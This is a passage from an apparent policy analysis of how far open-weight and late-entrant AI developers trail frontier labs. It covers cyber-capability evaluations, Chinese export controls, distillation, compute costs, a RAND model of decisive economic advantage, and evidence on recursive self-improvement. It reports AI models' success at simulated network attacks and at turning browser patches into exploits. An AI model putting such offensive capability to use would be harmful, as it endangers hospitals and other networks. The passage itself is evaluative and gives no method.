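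AISI warned that this narrowing might not continue. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing, and the models that GLM-5.2 matched all predated those jumps. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open models could follow that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models exploited an average of 20 of them fully enough to run an attacker's own code, while K3 did this with none.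 K3 was a clear advance for open models, but it was much further from the frontier in hacking than its Arena rankings suggested.

Later measurements suggest a longer lag than AISI's lower figure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. Open models trailed by about seven months in a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

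In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the overall lag could reach nine months. Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent American chips abroad, and American developers were making their models harder to distil. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. A recent change in the index's method had lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat, and the nine months is a journalist's projection, so neither figure shows how quickly the gap is growing. Together, the measurements fit a lag of four to ten months that has probably grown a little since early 2025.

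### Whether Chinese developers still publish weights

A state without its own developer benefits from this short lag only if someone keeps publishing weights. Most of the strongest recent open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers are still publishing weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Tom's Hardware lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model in November.

Alibaba has become less open. In August it said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, within a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It released its next flagship, Qwen 4, without weights, so customers can use it only through Alibaba's own service. Other companies still publish models but make them less capable in certain fields. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent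 reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The Chinese government may also restrict exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The draft covers models with at least two trillion parameters and models ranked among the world's top ten (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports a further threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on data that China considers important. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold.

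The draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. Consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants everyone to know it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

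If the strongest developers stopped publishing model weights, a state that depended on them would have only the copies it had already downloaded. American companies also publish weights, though mostly for smaller models. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

### Distillation, published methods and hired researchers

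A late entrant that wants to train models itself can avoid repeating much of the leaders' work by learning from them. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers whether this would be enough for a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up.

Ho thinks distillation helps most. To distil DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step, a developer needs only about 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of its output. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling its models, may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Ho guesses from several imperfect comparisons that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

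Larger distilled models keep more of the original model's ability. R1 solved about 80 percent of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73 percent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 29 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding.

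The leaders can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private. These measures don't stop a late entrant from distilling an open-weight model on its own machines. Such a state would still be as far behind the leaders as the open model is, and further behind if distillation lost any of that model's capability.

Published methods also help late entrants catch up. Ho mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Knowing that something is possible helps a great deal, as Ford argued about rebuilding nuclear weapons.

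But the follower still has to work out which methods matter and then train a model, which might take another three months. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to do their own research even though they can read other people's papers. The leaders read those papers too, so a method that everyone can copy does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

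Researchers carry knowledge that companies don't publish, and some have moved from OpenAI to smaller rivals such as the French company Mistral AI. Others go the opposite way. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. A state might outbid these companies for a few researchers if it also had the compute to attract them.

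Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully close the gap, although he calls his evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. He thinks a late entrant could pass the leaders only by developing new methods of its own.

### What a fixed capability costs later

A state that only wants what today's best models can do has an easier task, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could control dangerous AI, estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60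 a year for developers catching up with a capability that already exists.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and his colleagues measured how well models predict the next word in a text, which leaves out most of what developers now do after initial training to make models reason and follow instructions. The higher estimate is for developers that are catching up, who can also learn from the stronger models that already exist.

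The data Epoch AI published with its index can support either kind of estimate, depending on which models one compares. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly below GPT-5, which was less than six months older, but used about an eleventh of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall more than a hundredfold in a year. However, Epoch's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative, and OpenAI had no reason to minimise the compute it used, so a single pair like this is a poor basis for a forecast.

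Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, the price of compute stays the same, and frontier training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year. The first column gives three possible rates at which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

| Yearly reduction | Reproducing today's capability in three years | A frontier training run in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $37 million | $125 billion |
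| 6 times | $4.6 million | $125 billion |
| 16 times | about $240,000 | $125 billion |

Even at the slowest rate, a state that waited three years could reproduce today's frontier model for less than 4 percent of its original cost. But matching the leaders at that point would cost 125 times as much as matching them today. Better methods do not lower the cost of parity, because the leaders use them too and spend the savings on more capable models.

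Both projections could be wrong. Fivefold growth cannot continue for long, since a single $125 billion training run would cost more than a sixth of what five of the largest American technology companies together plan to invest this year. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the frontier run would cost $8 billion, which a rich country could afford. The estimates of reproduction costs are also too low, because they leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. They also assume that the late entrant can use the improved methods, which it may not be able to do if developers stop publishing them or if its own engineers lack the experience to apply them.

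Running a model of a given capability also gets cheaper over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

### Companies that started late

Several companies have reached the frontier, or come close to it, after a late start. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. By July 2025, xAI had a model, Grok 4, that scored 147 on Epoch's index. This matched OpenAI's o3, released in April, although GPT-5 passed both a month later. Epoch's speculative estimates suggest that xAI used over seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5. xAI recruited researchers from established laboratories, and Musk could raise billions of dollars and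 build a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, relied more on efficiency. Its R1 model matched several of o1-preview's scores a little over four months after OpenAI released that early version of its o1 reasoning model. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as the finished o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. DeepSeek's parent company, a Chinese hedge fund, already had a team working on AI and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale.

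Meta reorganised its AI work after its Llama 4 models disappointed users in 2025, and offered leading researchers enormous salaries. Its next major model, Muse Spark, scored 155 in April 2026, about the same as a Claude model from February and less than three points behind the best GPT model then available. Meta is an imperfect example of restarting, though, because it had never stopped developing AI. It had one of the world's largest stocks of chips throughout, and advertising profits to pay for more.

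Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is closer to what a European government might hope for. In April 2024 its Mixtral 8x22B scored 121, about level with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released ten months earlier. That was impressive for a one-year-old company with far less money than xAI, but the model was still well behind the best ones of the time.

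These four cases show that a new organisation can catch up quickly, but they all relied on people who had been training large models in other laboratories or teams until shortly before. A state that had abstained for ten years might have no such people at home, and those it hired abroad would need chips that another government might refuse to export. Three of the four companies also entered when reaching the frontier took much less compute. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 used more than twenty times the compute of the original GPT-4.

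The measured lags have the same limitation. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have trained one model after another, and their engineers learned something from each about how to build the next. Their record shows how far behind a determined follower stays while it keeps working, but none of them stopped for years and then came back. Epoch also measures the lag of the best open-weight model on each day, whichever company made it. A state with a single national project would depend on one follower, and most followers lag further behind than the best one.

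North Korea's restart of its nuclear programme after an eight-year freeze is a closer test of re-entry, but the country had kept its plants and staff, and the technical task was the same as before the freeze. No state has yet tried the equivalent in AI, so the strongest evidence for catch-up better supports staying in the field behind the leaders than leaving and returning.

### Using AI instead of building it

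Some writers think this limitation hardly matters because most states don't need to build frontier models. In their adoption-first view, a country gains most by using AI in its hospitals, factories and ministries, and can leave building models to others. Leicht and Ball want middle powers to compete on adoption, and the economist Luis Garicano has made a similar case for Europe.

Its supporters disagree about how good the models have to be. Leicht and Ball mean frontier AI, which requires continued access to the leaders' models. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that for the vast majority of uses, from shipping to healthcare, a model near the frontier is enough if people integrate it properly into their work. That makes adoption possible with open-weight models, even for a state that has lost access to the leaders' models.

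*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, takes this case furthest. Späth thinks the United States and China are racing to build the best models, but that other states can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building any, so those that try to compete at the frontier are pursuing the wrong goal. His argument relies on the tendency of open models to close the gap within months, which he calls the rubber-band dynamic, and he says it will hold only "for now".

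Some evidence suggests that near-frontier models are good enough for valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. Many South Korean developers have also turned to open weights. Of the 1,845 models they published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent were adapted from Chinese models and only 14.9 percent from Korean ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026). The South Korean government is nonetheless paying for domestic alternatives because it worries about depending on foreign technology.

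Adoption could also make a later return easier. Engineers who run and adapt open models learn part of what they would need to train one, much as Japan's civil fuel plants keep nuclear skills in use. But they would not learn to manage a training run on tens of thousands of chips, the experience a late entrant would find hardest to buy.

The adoption-first position is weakest where a state's AI has to compete with someone else's. Wired-Gov's statement concedes that some military uses may need models that are milliseconds faster than the enemy's. In cyber defence, the difference between models can decide whether an attack works. K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models completed it in six and seven. A network that is safe enough against an attacker using K3 may not be safe against one using either of those closed models.

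Some cyber defence does not depend on having the best model. AISI's range had no active defenders, and many real attacks fail against organisations that install updates promptly and limit who can reach important systems. But even an open-weight model can shorten the time they have to install updates. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

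AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. This only helps defenders who have access to those closed models. A state that relies on open weights gets each new capability on the same day as the criminals who might use it against its hospitals, and months after any hostile government that has its own frontier model.

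## When an AI lead grows and when it closes

People who expect an AI lead to be permanent and people who expect others to catch up disagree about how fast the leader's advantages build on each other and how fast its methods, products and equipment spread to everyone else. Sytsma (2026) compares these two speeds in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, using an economic model he developed at RAND, an American research organisation.

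When the leader's feedback is stronger than diffusion, the gap keeps widening until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage. When diffusion is stronger, the leader's first-mover advantage is only temporary. The size of a lead alone therefore doesn't determine whether it lasts. Sytsma does not claim that the leader would use its wealth to coerce anyone.

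His model assumes a later stage than today's frontier AI: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as AI that can replace human workers in any task. In an appendix, he lets AGI replace workers only imperfectly and finds that this changes how quickly a lead turns into extra income but doesn't rule out a decisive advantage.

### Three gaps and three equations

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and either can be a single country. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, covers the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI.

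All the gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The equations give the change in each gap per year:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if it does)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
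|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if imitation closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Speed at which the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Speed at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the technology improves through wider use | 0 to 1 |
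| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to a lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The technology equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh because a bloc learns only from AI that it runs, not from AI it wants to deploy but lacks the hardware to run. If nothing else acted on the technology gap, a λx of −0.14 would halve it about every five years.

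Sytsma calculates the income gap, Δy, as αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz). Δκ is the gap per worker in ordinary capital, such as factories and buildings, and α is capital's share of income, which he sets at 0.3. Deployment depends on the number of AI workers per person and on η, the productivity of each AI worker relative to a human, which he varies from 1 to 16.

### Fast or slow capital, slack or binding hardware

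Sytsma divides the model into four cases by combining fast or slow capital with slack or binding hardware. Capital is fast if investors respond to higher productivity almost at once, which makes the income gap equal to Δx + Δz. If capital is slow, the capital gap moves toward the income gap by only 7 to 12 percent of the remaining distance each year. Hardware is slack if the leader has enough to deploy all the AI it wants, and binding if it doesn't.

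| | Slack hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Feedback between technology and deployment decides the outcome | The outcome depends on how fast extra income pays for more hardware |
| Slow capital | The same feedback decides, but incomes diverge more slowly | Income, hardware and technology reinforce each other with delays |

The blocs can move between cases. A leader may start with spare hardware, deploy AI quickly and then run short of chips.

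### When a small gap grows

The head starts fade, so Sytsma sets φ, ξ and ψ to zero and works out whether any remaining gap will grow or shrink. He uses matrix algebra, but simpler steps lead to the same conditions.

If technology is self-reinforcing (λx is above 0), the technology gap adds to its own growth, and no other term in its equation can shrink it, because β cannot be negative. The gap therefore widens in all four cases, whatever the other values in his ranges.

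Even if λx is negative, the lead can grow through a deployment flywheel, in which wider use improves the technology and better technology widens use. If hardware is slack and the deployment gap stays at Δz for a while, the technology gap settles at Δx = βΔz/|λx|, where learning from use offsets imitation.

A technology gap of that size pushes the deployment gap up by ρ times as much, while λz pulls it down. The push is stronger if βρ divided by the size of λx is greater than the size of λz. Multiplying both sides by the size of λx gives the condition for divergence:

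βρ > λxλz

Both λs are negative here, so their product is positive. The lead grows if learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than imitation and adoption erode them.

When hardware binds, Δh takes the place of Δz in the technology equation, and with fast capital the income gap becomes Δx + Δh. The hardware equation is then μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh. The same steps as before give the condition for a hardware-reinvestment loop:

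βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this loop, the leader's extra income buys hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and experience with that AI improves the technology. A chip shortage limits the leader at first, but it can protect the lead if the follower is too poor to buy its way out of the same shortage.

Slow capital doesn't change either condition. When hardware is slack, the capital gap has no effect on technology or deployment. When hardware is binding, Sytsma gives a longer set of conditions, but the decisive one reduces to the same inequality. Slow capital therefore gives a follower more time but doesn't change whether the lead grows or closes.

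### Checking the conditions by hand

Sytsma illustrates the model with four archetypes, each a set of values. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and leads fade quickly. The "stable gap" has moderate imitation and feedback. The flywheel archetype combines strong feedback with fast imitation, and in the "intelligence explosion" λx is positive. The table applies the two conditions to each set of values.

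| Archetype | βρ | λxλz | Gap with slack hardware | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Gap with binding hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Closes | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Closes |
| Flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | Grows | 0.015 | 0.005 | Grows |

Only a hardware shortage keeps the stable gap from growing. As deployment spreads, the leader reaches the limit of its hardware, and its extra income doesn't buy more fast enough to keep the lead growing. With unlimited chips, the leader's feedback would be more than three times as strong as it needs to be for the gap to grow.

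Even then, the gap closes slowly. Solving the binding-hardware equations for these values gives a long-run decline of about 2.2 percent a year, so the gap takes roughly 32 years to halve. A government that watched it for a decade could reasonably conclude that it was permanent.

In the flywheel archetype, a hardware shortage slows the leader but does not stop it. The logarithmic gap eventually grows by about 70 percent a year when hardware is not a constraint and by about 15 percent when it is. The slower rate makes a big difference to a follower trying to respond, but the follower still falls further behind.

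### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from his ranges. Half the runs had fast capital and half had slow capital, and the leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months before fading.

Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of capital. A longer head start made little difference to that share but had more effect on how far apart the blocs ended up. The share of runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62 percent, with a 24-month head start and fast capital. If the blocs started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

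Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. These runs took about ten years on average. The hardware-reinvestment loop accounted for 80 of the other 82 runs. The flywheel alone accounted for only two, because a leader that deploys AI fast enough to do this usually runs short of hardware.

In the remaining diverging runs the gap was much smaller, with the leader's income on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma still classes these as decisive advantages because the gap would keep growing, but the follower at that point would be about as far behind as many prosperous countries are today.

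He also tested whether a follower could stop a leader that already had five times its income. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

The strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5 percent of runs with self-reinforcing technology and 92.8 percent of runs without it. When it failed in the self-reinforcing runs, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Strong containment prevented the gap in 0.8 percent of the self-reinforcing runs and 19.3 percent of the others. Strong denial worked more often in the self-reinforcing runs if it began while the gap was still small, succeeding in about a quarter of them.

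### Why these shares are not probabilities

The results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is above zero. Every positive value makes the gap diverge, so that choice determined the outcome of most runs. He presents the exercise as a map of possibilities, and it does not show that the leader has an 80 percent chance of pulling away.

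The runs with a negative λx, of which there should be about 1,500, look quite different. More than half converged, and only about 5 percent reached a hundredfold gap. So the simulations are much less useful as evidence that AI research reinforces itself than they are to someone who already has a view on whether it does.

The lower limit of −0.30 comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value, where a standard assumption is 15 percent a year. The upper limit is much more speculative. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He also assumes that half of software progress matters and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

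He also puts that number in the wrong term of the equation. It is the extra growth per year that a leader with automated research would get, but λx multiplies the existing gap, so the extra growth itself increases as the gap widens. A constant speed-up belongs in φ, where it would still widen the gap, but steadily, without the acceleration that produces the most extreme results.

The equations give absurd results when λx is high. If a leader starts with technology 10 percent better and λx is 0.1, with no other feedback, its technology is about twice as good after 20 years. If λx is 0.5, the ratio after 20 years is a number with more than 900 digits. No real economy could behave like that, so something the model leaves out would have to limit the gap.

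Catch-up may be stronger at larger gaps, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that this would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The size of that gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. For example, if the technology gap Δx grows by 0.1Δx − cΔx² a year and c is 0.02, the gap settles at 5, which means the leader's technology is about 150 times as good. If c is 0.05, it settles at 2, or about seven times as good.

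A finite gap can also persist without self-reinforcement. In Sytsma's model, the leader's head start fades within a few years, but a leader that keeps outspending its rivals on research might keep φ above zero indefinitely. The gap would then settle at φ divided by the size of λx. If φ were 0.1 and λx were −0.14, the leader's technology would stay about twice as good as its rivals'. This fits the fairly steady lag of open-weight models better than convergence or runaway divergence does.

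The interventions' poor results against self-reinforcing technology also follow partly from how the model is set up. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx starts above 0.06, it stays positive and the gap keeps growing. A policy that spread the leader's methods more widely might lower λx much more, but Sytsma didn't test one. The 92.8 percent success rate in the other runs is based on only about 80 cases.

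### What the model leaves out about late entry

All the interventions weaken the leader. None tests what happens when a follower stays out for years and then starts to build, as a late entrant would.

In the model, the size of the starting gap doesn't affect whether the gap eventually closes. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else matters, a tenfold technology gap shrinks to about threefold after five years and to less than twofold after ten. A state that waited longer would still catch up, but it would take more time. If λx is positive, a state that waited never catches up, whether it waited a month or a decade. The model is therefore of little use for estimating how long a state could safely abstain.

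The test probably also overstates how well a late entrant would do. Sytsma's closing speeds reflect the follower's own efforts and its capacity to absorb foreign technology. A state that isn't building makes little such effort, so its technology and hardware gaps might hardly close until it enters. A better test would hold the follower's catch-up near zero for ten years, then start it at different speeds.

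The model also does not explicitly include trade between the blocs, so a follower cannot rent the leader's AI, although Sytsma notes that both sides might gain if the leader exported AI-intensive products. A state that does not develop AI but freely uses foreign models would probably trail the leader less in deployment than in technology, so its income loss might be smaller than in the model.

A rival can match a leader's AI model and still lack the hardware and deployment to earn as much from it. RAND's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, makes this point about DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release suggested to many people that followers would always catch up.

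### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

Better AI may make the leader's research grow faster than the follower's, while imitation lets the follower share in the results. The first effect can make λx positive only if better AI makes research accelerate within a single country, and only if the effect is large enough to outweigh imitation.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the effect within one system in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. This is a stricter test than whether AI helps with AI research, which it plainly does.

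In their model, researchers and AI together improve algorithmic efficiency, so a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. Greater efficiency produces more capable AI, which then helps find the next improvement. But improvements also get harder to find, as they have in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so the help from AI has to grow faster than the difficulty does. Fully automating research would not guarantee this.

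The condition for self-sustaining acceleration comes down to three numbers, whose product must be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The economists estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where the last number is about 6.5, meaning that doubling either algorithmic efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 points. They cannot measure the middle number directly, but dividing 1 by 6.5 shows that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

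Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model increased its research effort by 15 percent.

The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of less than 15 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of about 9 percent per point, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same period.

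### How uncertain that answer is

The 15 percent threshold depends on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year but also cite one of tenfold, which covers more of what developers do. If research inputs still tripled each year, tenfold progress would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. Progress of 2.5 times a year would raise the threshold to about 18 percent.

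However, making engineers more productive doesn't increase total research effort by the same amount, because experiments also need compute. Salaries account for about a third of the cost of training models, according to one estimate in the paper. If that share roughly reflects how much engineers contribute to research, a 9 percent gain in their productivity raises total research effort by only about 3 percent, well below even the lower threshold.

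METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models and employs two of the economists, describes the calibration as "very loose" and considers the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. Its own survey of other technical workers also suggests smaller gains. They thought AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and even the upper figure would mean only about 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

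These are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models could be contributing more per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At $600 a day, that would be $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

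Spending on that scale suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change, from people writing all the code to agents writing and editing whole files. The company's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since agents may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

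Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on deciding what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant than code volume because choosing good experiments is one of the skills that could limit automated research.

### Why an acceleration might fade

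*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the ones within easy reach. An agent may find many improvements soon after a developer starts using it and then run out of easy ones, so a rapid start would be weak evidence that the pace will last.

METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the already optimised code and up to $10,000 each to improve it. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions. The test is from July 2026, so it doesn't cover later models, and the best ideas for a small model may not carry over to a large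 one.

Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved process needed no compute, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then slows as the unimproved part comes to use most of the compute.

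A spurt would make λx positive for some months. The leader could build a large lead in that time, and followers could begin closing it once the spurt ended. This would harm a state that needed parity immediately much more than one that could wait. Sytsma's simulations cannot show this pattern because each run holds λx constant for 20 years.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI learns most easily where it can check its own answers, as in programming and mathematics. A leader's models could therefore become much better at AI research without improving as fast at medicine or administration. The leader would pull ahead on some benchmarks while a follower remained competitive in much of the economy. But a system extremely good at research might find a more efficient way to learn other work, and the lead could then spread to those fields.

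The economists don't treat any of these limits as proof that the acceleration would fade, and they say they cannot rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR doesn't consider the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming. AI research was probably not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but it seems to have been moving closer to that point.

### Whether money could widen the gap instead

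If λx is still negative, the leader could pull away through the hardware-reinvestment loop. Sytsma's lowest value for μ, 0.003, corresponds to extra AI investment of about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, close to what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. If the technology and hardware gaps each close at a rate of 0.15 a year, the loop cannot sustain itself at that level of investment, even with β at its maximum of 1.

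At a moderate β of 0.5, μ would have to be about 0.035, or roughly 3.5 percent of GDP by the same conversion. The United States may not be very far below that. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, which is over 2 percent of American GDP, although some of it will go abroad or into things other than AI. The comparison is rough because μ measures how strongly hardware responds to a lead in income, not the total amount invested.

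The link from income to hardware is also weaker than in the model. Developers pay for much of their compute with investors' money, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so their spending depends on investors' expectations as well as AI revenue. A change in investors' confidence could speed up or break the loop before the economic gains arrive. Followers can also raise money if they persuade investors that they have a chance.

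### Signs that the regime is changing

The clearest sign of self-sustaining acceleration would be a measured gain in research effort of more than about 15 percent per index point. This threshold should be revised as estimates of algorithmic progress improve. Self-reported productivity isn't reliable enough to measure the gain. Instead, an AI company could randomly assign newer models to some research teams and older models to others, then compare how much progress each team made with the same compute.

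As an easier check, the economists propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help little, compute is the bottleneck, and better AI researchers would not speed up progress much either.

It would also help to know how much companies spend on running AI researchers. The economists suggest that the gain in research effort roughly equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. A 15 percent gain would require a share of just over half at the upper factor, and at the lower factor even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would not quite be enough. The factor comes from research published in 2023 and may be out of date, and no developer publishes the share.

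A faster rise on Epoch's index would be ambiguous by itself, because companies are also buying more chips and hiring more people. An acceleration while growth in compute and staff stayed the same or slowed would be better evidence. It would also have to last through several generations of models, since a single jump could be temporary.

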